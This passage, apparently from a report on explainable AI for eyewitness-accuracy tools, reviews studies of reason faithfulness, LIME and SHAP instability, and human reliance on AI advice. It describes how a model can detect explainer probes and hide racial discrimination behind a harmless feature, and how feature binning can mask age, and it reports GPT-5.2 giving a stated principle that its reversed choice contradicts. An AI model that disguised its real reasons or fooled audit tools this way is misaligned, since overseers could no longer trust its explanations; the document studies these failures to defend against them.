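Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic, partly because they used a more forgiving test. If a reason is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in similar cases. They collected answers and reasons from 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were then among the most capable. The questions were yes-or-no predictions about such things as heart disease and income, plus some moral dilemmas. Five other AI models then tried to predict each model's answer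 to a slightly different case, with and without seeing its reason. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons delivered:

gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the reasons and 76% with them, the gain is 20%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 30 points it could have risen. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and every model's reasons helped. A model's own reasons also helped more than reasons written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

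This last result bears on a dispute about whether language models have special knowledge of how they reach their answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that they probably don't, because a model generates its explanation in the same way as its prediction and has no record of the process to consult. But if they have no such knowledge, it is hard to see why a model's own reasons should work better than a stronger model's. Still, a gain of 37% leaves most of the missing accuracy unrecovered, so any such knowledge is partial.

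In the same experiment, 5–15% of the reasons led all five predictors to the wrong answer, with the highest rates among the smallest models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car carry on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

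Larger models do not reliably give more faithful reasons. Mayne and colleagues cite two conflicting results from 2025. Siegel's team found that reasons became more faithful as models grew, and Matton's team found the opposite. In their own data, Mayne and colleagues found that larger models did better in two families of openly available models, but they saw no clear trend among the commercial ones. They also quote Anthropic's 2025 statement about Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

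None of these experiments used eyewitness statements, and the readers in Mayne's were AI models, so the gains may not carry over to a juror reading a single reason. A generated reason is also weaker evidence about the model than a template filled in from measured effects. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that asking a language model for explanations can make its predictions less accurate.

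### Explanations that change from run to run

A six-word statement has 64 possible subsets of words, which a computer can test in moments, but a 30-word statement has more than a billion. LIME and Kernel SHAP therefore test a random sample, and a different sample gives slightly different results. If a detective runs LIME twice on the same statement, "eyes" might lower the witness's score by 4 points the first time and 7 the second.

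This weakness of LIME is well known. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists it among the method's four main problems, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) notes that LIME remains popular despite it. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured it on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. He explained the same 120 predictions several times with each method, and LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP. The two methods did not use the same amount of computation, so the comparison is specific to the settings he chose.

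Developers can get the same chart every time by fixing the random sample. That helps if a court needs to reproduce an exhibit, but it hides how much the chart varies between samples without reducing that variation. Drawing several samples and showing the range of values for each word would be more honest.

More computing power doesn't stop an explanation from depending on how developers prepare the data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) explained one person's prediction twice with the same model. Age was the most important feature when they used the person's exact age, but it dropped to fifth when they grouped ages into 12 bands. In other tests, merging the White category with either the Asian or the Black category cut the importance of race to almost nothing.

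Hwang and colleagues often saw drops like this. Where age had been the most important feature, grouping frequently moved it down three to five places. In Patel's census model, grouping ages barely changed the order of the features. But for between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the grouping, it changed SHAP's figure for age by more than random sampling normally would, while the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed the same. Patel also shows that, for Kernel SHAP, grouping ages is mathematically identical to explaining the original model for people whose ages have been rounded, so the second chart correctly explains a slightly different input.

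The developer of an eyewitness tool faces the same sort of choice. The tool could treat "eyes", "nose" and "chin" as three separate features or as a single feature, "mentions part of the face". If a witness named all three, the first version would show three words in faint orange, and the second would show one phrase in strong orange.

Randomness in training can also affect explanations, because two copies of a model trained on the same data can end up with different parameters. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) reports that explanations were almost perfectly stable across copies on a simple task built around first names, and slightly less stable when the researchers shuffled the words. Whether this is a problem for witness statements depends on how much the model relies on word order.

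### Hiding the real cue

The errors described so far are accidental, but a developer can also produce a misleading chart on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how, using data that included the criminal records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida.

LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on altered copies of real inputs, which tend to look unlike the originals. The researchers trained a detector to tell the two apart. They then built a model that classified real defendants purely by race but switched to a harmless feature whenever the detector flagged an altered copy. Because the model used the harmless feature on most of the copies, the LIME and SHAP charts pointed to that feature, even though the model still discriminated against real people.

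Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (*SHLIME*, 2025) repeated the experiment on the same defendants and got nearly identical results. Fooling LIME required a good detector, but a much cruder one was enough to start fooling SHAP. They proposed multiplying the two methods' results together, which was harder to fool. But they tested this defence only against attacks designed for LIME or SHAP alone, and someone who knew about it could design a new attack. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), which proposes a different way of explaining predictions, includes a test against models built to mislead LIME and SHAP.

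Hwang and colleagues showed that cheating may not require a special model. A company worried about a discrimination claim could keep its model and try different age bands until age looked unimportant. Each choice of bands would look like routine data preparation.

An honest developer can run into a milder version of Slack's problem. Deleting random words from "I'm certain. I remember his eyes" can leave "certain his". A language model trained on whole sentences may respond unpredictably to a phrase no witness would say. If it does, the chart partly reflects how the model handles gibberish.

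An officer can reduce this risk by swapping whole sentences. Replacing "I remember his eyes" with "I recognize him" produces a statement a real witness might make, so the test shows how the model's predictions differ between two realistic statements. The swap would also be much harder for a rigged model to detect. Mayne and colleagues followed the same principle when they took most of their comparison cases from real data instead of inserting random words. But the officer would have to try quite a few replacements, since each swap tests only one pair of statements.

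### Models that need no separate explanation

Another answer is a model that people can follow from start to finish. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Such an interpretable model for eyewitnesses might fit on a card. The points here are invented, but Ayala's team found the cues useful.

| What the officer records | Points |
|---|---|
| The witness says they are certain | +2 |
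| The witness chose within ten seconds | +1 |
| The witness matched one face to memory ("that's him") | +1 |
| The witness compared the faces ("he looks the most like him") | −2 |

| Total | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted accuracy | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% | 88% |

Suppose the robbery witness took 20 seconds. The witness gets 2 points for certainty and nothing else, so the card gives 73%. A juror could redo this sum in the jury room and would also see that mentioning the eyes makes no difference.

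The card also shows disagreements over scoring that a complex model might hide among millions of parameters. One officer might count "I remember his eyes" as matching a face to memory, and another might not. Counting it would add a point and raise the prediction to 82%. The defence could ask why the officer chose one reading over the other, and the jury could follow the answer.

*LIMEtree* (2020), which proposes a more faithful replacement for LIME, cites an article by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In its title, she urges developers to stop explaining black boxes when the stakes are high and to use interpretable models instead. The discussion of LIME above supports her. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful unless it describes the entire model. Any explanation simple enough to read must therefore be wrong about a complex model in some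 cases, and the reader can't tell which ones. The card doesn't have this problem because its explanation is the model itself.

The usual objection to simple models is that they may be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee say that complex models are often the most accurate on large datasets, and Prajescu and Confalonieri say that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability should help guide the choice of method. If a complex model flags mistaken witnesses whom the card would miss, insisting on the card because it is easier to read could send innocent people to prison.

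The card may lose useful information about eyewitnesses. Gettleman found that much of this information lay in how a witness's certainty and justification combine, and the card has no row for combinations. Adding a few rows would help, but the card would soon be too long to use. However, Greenspan and her colleagues found that a language model ten times larger was no better at classifying how confident witnesses were, so extra complexity doesn't always help.

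Developers can measure how much accuracy a card loses by testing it and a complex model on the same identifications. If the card did nearly as well, it would be hard to justify using anything else on a defendant. If it did much worse, courts would have to choose between accuracy and openness. A model with hundreds of weights would be a poor compromise, because no juror could follow it even though it is open to inspection in principle.

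A juror can see that the officer properly applied the card's rule of +2 for certainty. But even with a model this simple, the juror can't tell from the card whether witnesses who are certain deserve the 2 points.

### The same chart at 55%

An explanation can expose a bad cue when the reader already knows that the cue is irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages in online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME showed that one prediction depended on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test messages had the same pattern, so the 94% was a poor guide to the model's accuracy elsewhere.

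The chart was useful there because everyone knows that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, but few people know whether witnesses who mention a culprit's eyes are more often wrong. Many already distrust such witnesses, so they may take an orange "eyes" as confirmation, though it shows only that the model also lowers its estimate for that word. The chart can't show whether mentioning eyes predicts error, but a psychologist might take it as a reason to test that.

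The explanation is even less useful for checking the 75% itself. Suppose that witnesses who said things like "I'm certain. I remember his eyes" were correct 75% of the time in the experiments that trained the model. A police department then uses the tool on lineups in which the suspect often stands out, and witnesses there who say the same words are correct only 55% of the time. Because the model and the statement are the same, the tool still shows 75%, with "certain" in green and "eyes" in orange, in the same shades as before.

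Improving LIME or SHAP would not change this, because neither formula has a term for whether any witness was right. Both use the model's predictions for different versions of a statement, and SHAP may also use a set of background statements for comparison. The points card has the same limitation, since its points add up to 2 and its prediction is 73% whatever happens in the department's lineups.

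A chart can therefore help with the first check, faithfulness, if the method is sound and the developer is honest. It can also raise questions about the second, cue validity. It may even give someone a reason to doubt a claim about the tool's accuracy, as "Posting" did, but it is not evidence that such a claim is true.

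## Experiments in which people judged eyewitnesses with an AI's help

Chad Dodson, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and David Dobolyi named the featural justification effect, in which people discount confident witnesses who cite a visible feature. In *Misinterpreting eyewitness expressions of confidence* (2015), they asked people to translate a witness's words into a number. People gave the same confident words a lower number if the witness then mentioned a feature of the face.

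Witnesses to real crimes quite often justify an identification by mentioning a physical feature. Roughly 30% did so in a study of identification statements from 183 criminal cases, mostly armed robberies, cited in *Judging guilt and accuracy* (Dodson and Dobolyi, 2017).

### What a mention of the eyes costs a witness

In the first of the four experiments from 2017, 300 people looked online at eight lineups of six faces each. A red box marked the face a witness had supposedly picked, and the witness's statement appeared with it. A third of the people read only an expression of confidence, such as "I am positive". Another third also read a reason that mentioned a visible feature ("I remember his chin"), and the rest read a reason that only the witness could judge ("I would never forget him"). Everyone then rated how likely the accused was to be guilty, from 50% to 100%.

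When the witness was highly confident, the average rating was 79% with no reason, 82% with a reason only the witness could judge, and 69% with a reason that cited a feature. Each of the eight reasons that cited a feature scored below all eight of the others, so the gap didn't come from one or two odd phrases. When the witness was less confident, such as "pretty sure", the three averages were within three points of each other.

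People marked down highly confident witnesses who mentioned a feature, even when they understood how sure the witnesses were. Dodson and Dobolyi found this in the second experiment of their 2017 paper, with 480 people. When the witness mentioned a feature, guilt ratings on a scale from 1 to 6 fell by 0.85 points if the witness expressed confidence in words and by 0.92 if the witness said "100%". This counted against the explanation that people misread the words, for example by taking "I'm certain" followed by a remark about the chin to mean 80%. Dodson and Dobolyi had recommended in 2015 that police collect numbers to avoid such misreadings.

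The third experiment used only numbers for confidence and asked 240 people how accurate the identification was. These are the averages for highly confident witnesses:

| What the witness added to "I am 100% certain" | Rated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% |
| A reason only the witness could judge | 86% |
| A visible feature | 64% |

The often repeated figure of "nearly 25%" less accurate comes from these gaps of 23 and 22 percentage points. Moderately confident witnesses also did worse here, by 12 to 14 points.

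Dodson and Dobolyi think people check the feature a witness mentions. When they read "I remember his nose", they look at the nose, and if it seems ordinary, they doubt that the witness could have recognized the man by it. "I would never forget him" mentions no feature to check, so they accept it. A fourth experiment tested this explanation on 546 people by varying how many faces they saw. The discount was largest when people saw a full lineup, moderate when they saw a single face and minimal when they saw no face.

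If that is right, one remedy that needs no AI is to have a second officer rate the statement without seeing the photographs. But that officer would also miss whatever only the photographs show, such as the goatee that made Uriah Courtney stand out.

People's ratings also varied slightly with the suspect's race. In the third experiment, when the witness was only moderately confident, people rated identifications of white suspects at 66% and of black suspects at 61%, although the researchers had matched statements to lineups at random. A tool that reads only the witness's words would give the same statement the same score whatever the suspect's race. The studies with AI help focused on the larger effect, people's lower ratings of identifications when witnesses mentioned features.

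### Whether the discount is a mistake

These ratings could not be right or wrong, because there was no robbery or witness and the researchers had picked the boxed faces at random. The experiments show that people discount a confident witness who mentions a feature, but calling this a bias assumes that such witnesses are about as accurate as other confident witnesses.

There is some evidence for that assumption. Dodson and Dobolyi cite a 2012 study by Reinitz and colleagues in which people recognized faces more accurately when they remembered a specific feature than when the face merely seemed familiar. If the same is true of witnesses, people in the first experiment were wrong to give a higher guilt rating after a highly confident witness said "He is very familiar" than after any remark about a feature. But the people in the 2012 study were also more confident when they remembered a feature,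 so the result may not hold among witnesses who are all equally confident.

A witness's reasons do carry some information. The University of Virginia's page on Dodson's research lists the way witnesses justify an identification as one of three factors linked to confident mistakes, along with face-recognition ability and decision time. Ayala and colleagues found that the language of a justification helped to predict accuracy whether the witness saw the faces all at once or one after another. In their work, though, the warning sign was a witness comparing the faces with each other, which someone who says "I remember his eyes" isn't doing.

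The listener's reasoning also has a weakness, because a nose that looks ordinary to a juror may still be the one the witness remembers. A discount of more than 20 points is hard to defend on this evidence, although a smaller one might be right.

### Adding the AI's prediction

Kelso, Grabman and colleagues (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?*, tested whether an AI's prediction would remove the effect. Their study appeared online in 2024, and Dodson and Dobolyi were the other two authors. The 1,010 participants saw a series of lineup identifications, each with a confident statement and either a featural reason ("I remember his eyes") or a recognition reason ("I remember him"). They rated how likely each identification was to be correct. The groups differed in what else they saw:

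| Group | Help from the AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | None |
| Prediction only | The AI's predicted accuracy |
| Prediction plus graphical explanation | The prediction, with particular words of the statement in colour |
| Cognitive forcing | Coloured words, in a display meant to make people think before they accepted the AI's answer |

Cognitive forcing refers to displays and procedures that stop people from simply adopting a machine's answer. For instance, a tool might make a detective enter an estimate before it shows its own. The detective has then already thought about the statement and can compare the AI's figure with their own.

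Neither Palo Alto University's summary of the study nor the University of Colorado Boulder's article names the method that chose the colours. Different methods can colour the same statement differently, so without knowing the method, nobody can tell whether the colours participants saw accurately reflected how the model worked.

People without AI help rated featural statements lower, as in earlier studies. People who had AI help but distrusted it did the same. Those who rated the AI as very useful judged the two kinds of statement about equally.

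Palo Alto University's summary concludes from this that training and design should help evaluators understand and value the AI's guidance. *I think that’s them*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Bucknellian, reports that Lauren Kelso, who led the study, similarly speculated that making people more familiar with AI might overcome their resistance.

The study doesn't show that raising people's opinion of the AI would reduce their bias, because the researchers could assign participants to displays at random but couldn't assign them opinions of the AI. A participant who never minded remarks about eyes would find the AI's figures sensible and might call the AI very useful for that reason. The lack of bias would then explain the good opinion, and raising other people's opinion of the AI wouldn't reduce their bias. To test this, researchers would have to change participants' opinions,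 perhaps by showing half of them a record of the AI's past successes, and then see whether the discount shrinks.

Even if such training worked, an officer who had learned to value the AI's guidance would probably also follow it more readily when it was wrong.

### Whether the colours did anything

According to Palo Alto University's summary, the prediction alone worked better than either display with coloured words. That would weaken the case for showing explanations with predictions, but the summary gives no figures for the result, and the claim doesn't appear in the passages it quotes from the paper.

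Kelso and colleagues had expected people to resist the AI's advice more when the witness mentioned a feature, and they expected the coloured words to strengthen this effect. That would make sense if the effect comes from people inspecting the feature, since colouring the word "eyes" prompts them to look at the eyes. People did resist more when the witness mentioned a feature, but they did so in all three groups with AI help, including the one that saw only a number. The researchers describe their predictions as "only partially supported".

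To rank the displays, researchers would need to measure the discount for featural statements under each one, with around 250 people in each group, and test whether the discounts differ by more than chance would produce. A discount that is statistically significant under one display but not another isn't enough. Suppose the discount is 7 points, give or take 6, with coloured words, and 4 points, give or take 6, with the number alone. Only the first is distinguishable from zero, but the difference between them is 3 points, give or take about 8, which could easily be due to chance.

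The quoted results therefore don't establish whether colours helped or hurt. A tool's developer would need some evidence that colours help to justify the extra clutter.

None of the displays in this study gave reasons in sentences, and no known experiment has had people judge eyewitnesses with the help of a written explanation. Such an experiment would be worth running. Colour can only mark the word "eyes", but a sentence could state how accurate confident witnesses who mention eyes have been in experiments, which is what a person who distrusts the remark most needs to know. A written explanation might also simply be more persuasive, even when it is wrong.

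### No mistaken witnesses

A more basic limitation of the first study is that, according to Palo Alto University, all the identifications were correct and made with high confidence. The AI's predictions ranged only from 63% to 86%, which Kelso and colleagues attributed to their materials.

Because every witness in the study was right, a higher rating was always closer to the truth. A participant who skipped the statements, ignored the AI and answered 100% every time would have been the most accurate. The study could detect underreliance, as when someone gave a featural statement 60% although the AI gave it 80%. It could not detect overreliance, or show whether coloured words help people spot a bad prediction, because the AI never rated a mistaken witness and never rated a correct one as probably wrong.

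The robbery witness described at the start, with a prediction of 75% and a remark about the eyes, would have fitted well into this study. A detective who followed the AI would have been less biased. But the study included no cases in which the man in the photograph was innocent, which are the cases the detective has to worry about.

Kelso and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They noted that people might respond quite differently to predictions outside the 63–86% range, and they left it to later research to find out whether an AI can help people tell correct identifications from mistaken ones.

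### Telling right from wrong

Kelso, Dobolyi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's help makes people better at judging eyewitness identifications. They state the result in the title of their article, *AI assistance improves people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect eyewitness lineup identifications*, published that May in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Kelso's master's thesis, from November 2024, breaks the result down by the kind of reason the witness gave.

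Without AI help, people were somewhat able to tell correct identifications from mistaken ones. The student newspaper quotes Kelso as saying they are "only somewhat better than chance" at it. AI help made people better at this when witnesses gave reasons based on features or recognition. When witnesses based their choice on familiarity, people with and without the AI did about equally well.

This is better evidence than the first study offers, because discrimination depends on which witnesses were right. People can't improve it by believing every witness more or every witness less. The gain for feature-based statements also means that AI help made people better at judging witnesses who mention features such as eyes, not just more willing to believe them.

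The lack of a gain for familiarity statements has at least two possible explanations. The AI's scores may have done little to distinguish accurate from mistaken witnesses who say things like "he's very familiar". Or the scores may have been good and people disregarded them. A developer would improve the model in the first case and the display in the second. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know how well the AI does by itself on those statements.

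The comparison with the AI alone also matters for the statements where people did improve. Kelso's term for the goal, according to the student newspaper, is complementarity, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Her thesis abstract compares people who had the AI's help with people who didn't, so it doesn't show whether the people with help did better than the AI alone. If the AI alone would have done better still, the people's involvement reduced accuracy, and a police department might reasonably ask why an officer should adjust the score.

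The thesis reports that people did better with an AI than without one. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), a paper about police lineups built around a match from a large gallery of photographs, seems to describe the same study as a comparison between an AI and people. It mentions research in which an AI tool predicted the reliability of identifications more accurately than human evaluators alone, particularly for feature-based and recognition-based reasons.

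That paper cites earlier eyewitness research but doesn't repeat the experiment. No other group is known to have replicated it, so the evidence on AI help with eyewitness statements comes from two studies by the same four researchers.

### Better judgments without checking

Both results, less bias and better discrimination, could come from people who never checked anything. Suppose a person forms an estimate of their own and then moves some way towards the AI's figure:

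final rating = own rating + w × (AI's prediction − own rating)

Here w is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who copies it. Take a person who would give a recognition statement 86% and a featural statement 64%, about what people gave in Dodson and Dobolyi's third experiment, and suppose the AI gives both 75%. If the person moves halfway, the ratings become 80.5% and 69.5%, and the gap between them falls from 22 points to 11. If the person copies the AI, the gap is zero. In general:

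gap afterwards = (1 − w) × person's own gap + w × gap between the AI's predictions

So if the AI treats the two kinds of statement alike, the bias shrinks in proportion to how closely people follow the AI. The bias disappeared in people who think an AI is very useful, and they presumably follow it more closely. They may have studied the coloured words and thought again about the eyes, but the result would look the same if they had only read the number.

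Discrimination can also improve in this way. The invented example below uses the same AI scores as the earlier example of discrimination, and the person again moves halfway towards them.

| Identification | Truth | Person alone | AI | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 66% | 90% | 78% |
| B | Correct | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| C | Correct | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| D | Mistaken | 80% | 70% | 75% |
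| E | Mistaken | 50% | 40% | 45% |

Alone, the person scores the correct identification higher in four of the six pairs and gets the other two wrong because D looks better than both A and C. The AI gets five right, and so does the person with the AI's help, which raises the person's discrimination from 67% to 83%. An experiment would correctly show that AI help improved the person's judgment, although the person with the AI did no better than the AI alone.

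Complementarity, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, wouldn't show that people had checked the AI's explanations either. When the two make different mistakes, averaging their estimates can cancel some of the errors and give a more accurate result than either estimate, even if nobody looks at the AI's reasons.

Evidence of checking would appear in the pair that is still in the wrong order. Both the person and the AI score D, a mistaken witness, above C, a correct one, so averaging their scores can't reverse the order. Someone would have to see why the AI gave D 70%, recognize that the reason was poor, and give D a lower score than the AI did. An experiment can detect this if it includes identifications that the AI gets badly wrong and compares people who see the AI's reasons with people who see only its number. It would then measure how often each group rejects the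 bad predictions and whether they still accept the good ones.

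## Whether explanations help people notice wrong predictions

Researchers have run similar experiments on many other tasks, including mazes, news stories and logic questions. None of those described here used eyewitness statements, so their relevance to a detective depends on how closely each task resembles judging a witness. The most important factor is whether participants could have worked out from what they were shown that the AI was wrong.

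### Scoring what people accept and reject

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person sees each answer and either accepts it or gives the opposite one. Accepting any of the 20 wrong answers is overreliance, and rejecting any of the 80 right ones is underreliance.

| What the person does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
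| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 95% of right answers, rejects 20% of wrong ones | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 95% of right answers, rejects 50% of wrong ones | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86 |

Someone who rejects only 20% of the wrong answers does no better than the AI, because the four mistakes they catch cancel out the four right answers they throw away. If the AI is right a share p of the time, and the person accepts a share a of its right answers and rejects a share r of its wrong ones, then

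final accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

The person improves on the AI only if they catch more mistakes than they create. This gets harder as the AI gets better. If the AI were right on 95 of the 100 questions, a person who still rejected 5% of its right answers would lose almost five correct answers and have only five mistakes to catch.

Explanations can raise people's scores without helping them notice more of the AI's mistakes. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a group of experiments in which explanations raised people's scores, but never above the AI's. The AI in those experiments was much more accurate than the people, so an explanation that merely persuaded them to accept every prediction would also have raised their scores.

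An eyewitness tool gives a percentage instead of a yes or no, which makes its wrong predictions harder to count, because one mistaken witness with a score of 75% doesn't show that the tool failed. Fok and Weld raise a similar objection to judging people's reliance on an AI by how each case turned out. Two loan applicants may have identical records and get the same recommendation, and then one repays and the other defaults. Calling the bank's reliance on the AI appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other would be odd. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether people relied on whoever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. But this kind of luck evens out over many cases, so researchers can still compare groups by how many right and wrong predictions they accepted.

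### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Checking the answer with the explanation has to take less effort than working it out from scratch.

Suppose an AI claims there is a way through a large maze. To check the claim on its own, a person has to solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the person only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the claim but can't refute it, because there may be another way through even if the line crosses a wall.

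A quoted source can also let people check an AI's answer. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, a reader can tell whether the answer is right by reading that sentence.

Highlighting is much less useful on a film review. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a review as positive and highlights text to support its answer. The reviewer begins by praising the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlights may accept the mistake. They can avoid this by reading the whole review, but then they have done the task without the AI's help.

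The green and orange words in a witness's statement resemble the highlights in the film review, but a witness's accuracy is harder to check. Anyone who distrusts the highlights in the review can read all of it to find out what the reviewer thought. Reading all of "I'm certain. I remember his eyes" doesn't reveal whether the man in the photograph is the robber. Camera footage or DNA might, but the coloured words don't help anyone find that evidence.

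An explanation can sometimes expose an obvious mistake, as LIME did when it highlighted the word "Posting". Fok and Weld think this seldom improves decisions, partly because AIs often make mistakes for plausible reasons. An AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who sees that reason may then reject a correct answer. If an eyewitness tool highlighted the officer's name as a reason for its score, a detective would know to ignore the score but still wouldn't know whether the witness was right.

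On this view, whether an explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer matters little for a single decision. A valid path through a maze shows that the maze can be solved, even if the AI reached its answer by some other method. A list of the model's weights, however faithful, doesn't show whether the answer is correct. Fok and Weld accept that explanations may still help developers and auditors find faults in a model.

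Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 tests from earlier studies. In 21 of them, people who received AI advice with explanations did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three they did, but so did people who saw only predictions and confidence scores. In the other five, the explanations appear to have caused the improvement. Those five are also the only tests in which Fok and Weld judged that people could verify the answer. One was on trivia, one on questions answered from Wikipedia, one on mazes, and two on multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

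The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld sorted the tests themselves, after the results were known. The match would be more convincing if they had predicted the results of new experiments.

### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, make a related argument in economic terms. They treat overreliance as a choice that people make, often without realizing it, when checking costs more effort than it seems to be worth. A simplified version of the idea is that people check if

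chance the AI is wrong × chance that checking fixes the mistake × value of a right answer > effort of checking

Suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking always fixes the mistake, and a right answer is worth $1. Checking is then worth up to 20 cents of effort, so an explanation that brings the effort of checking below that amount should make people check more.

The researchers tested this account with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which was real. In the main experiment, 340 people saw which exit a simulated AI had chosen, and half of them also saw its path highlighted. The AI was right 80% of the time. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), which took the most work to solve, but made no difference in small mazes (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes as well, so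 the saving in effort may have to be large before it changes what people do.

In other experiments in the series, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to check. Following a highlighted line, for example, takes less effort than following written directions ("left, up, right"). In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance fell when a right answer earned more money. In another, with 76 people, participants put a higher financial value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to understand.

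Explanations had an unusual advantage in these mazes because every wrong path visibly went through a wall. The coloured words in an eyewitness tool give no similar sign that a witness is mistaken.

Higher stakes achieve little when checking has almost no chance of fixing the mistake, because the left side of the inequality stays close to zero however much a right answer is worth. This applies even to a juror in a robbery trial, who has far more reason to think hard than someone solving mazes for a few dollars.

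### Coloured words and readable models

The experiment most similar to an eyewitness tool that colours words is about fake news. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Yao (2026) asked 70 people to judge whether 25 short news items were true or fake. They answered, saw one of five AI displays and answered again. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, the language model that Greenspan and her colleagues used to classify witnesses' confidence. It gave an answer with a percentage, and some displays also coloured words by their SHAP values.

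Yao deliberately chose items so that the AI was wrong on 10 of the 25.

| Display | Ended with the AI's answer when it was wrong | Ended with the AI's answer when it was right | Final accuracy | Rise in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 73.4% | 2.2 |
| Prediction only | 60.7% | 91.4% | 70.6% | 5.1 |
| Coloured words | 61.4% | 91.0% | 70.0% | 8.1 |
| Coloured words, revealed three at a time | 58.6% | 94.3% | 73.1% | 10.3 |
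| The same, plus a warning that the AI can fail | 52.1% | 87.6% | 71.7% | 4.6 |

The difference between 60.7% and 61.4% is one answer (85 out of 140 versus 86). Many of these people had agreed with the AI from the start, so Yao also counted how often people switched to the AI's wrong answer. This happened 45 times with the prediction alone and 46 times with the coloured words. The coloured words didn't help people notice mistakes, but people's confidence rose more with them than with the prediction alone.

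People may barely have looked at the colours. The median time on the advice screen was 2.6 seconds with the prediction alone and 4.0 seconds with the coloured words. Revealing the words gradually raised the median to 7.8 seconds, and people then switched to a wrong answer less often (31 times), but the statistical tests were inconclusive. The tests of the warning were also inconclusive, and the warning may have made people reject more of the AI's right answers.

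The thesis had 70 participants, too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from coloured words. Its results still support Fok and Weld's argument, because the words of a short news item, like those of a witness, often don't show whether the claim is true.

In older research, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) studied whether people spot a model's mistakes more easily when they can read the model, using models that predicted apartment prices. According to Yao, greater transparency made people better at working out what a model would predict, but not consistently better at detecting its errors. Similarly, jurors who can redo the sum on the points card from the earlier section on explanations may be no better at spotting the card's mistakes.

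### Written reasons on puzzles and law-school questions

Written reasons have a mixed record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested them on two tasks and got very different results.

In one task, 27 students solved pattern puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a language model's written reasons or a heatmap of the image. The explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. On puzzles that the AI got wrong, their accuracy was 34% both before and after the explanation.

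The researchers then gave ten difficult puzzles to 100 other students, in five groups of 20. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students without AI help averaged 24.6%. The four groups with help averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences among them could easily have been due to chance. Students who saw written reasons corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw a probability for each possible answer corrected 37.5%. The groups' correction rates didn't differ significantly either (p = .055).

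The other task used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. It had 80 students in four groups of 20, and the AI was again right on six of ten questions. "Corrected" in the table means the student chose the right answer when the AI was wrong.

| Display | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
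| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's reasons | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With a language model's reasons | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who saw the language model's reasons were more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. This is the clearest recent case of explanations helping. These students got about 2.4 more answers right out of ten than students who saw only the prediction. Most of that gain, about 1.6 answers, came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, and the other 0.8 came from correcting its wrong ones. Students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

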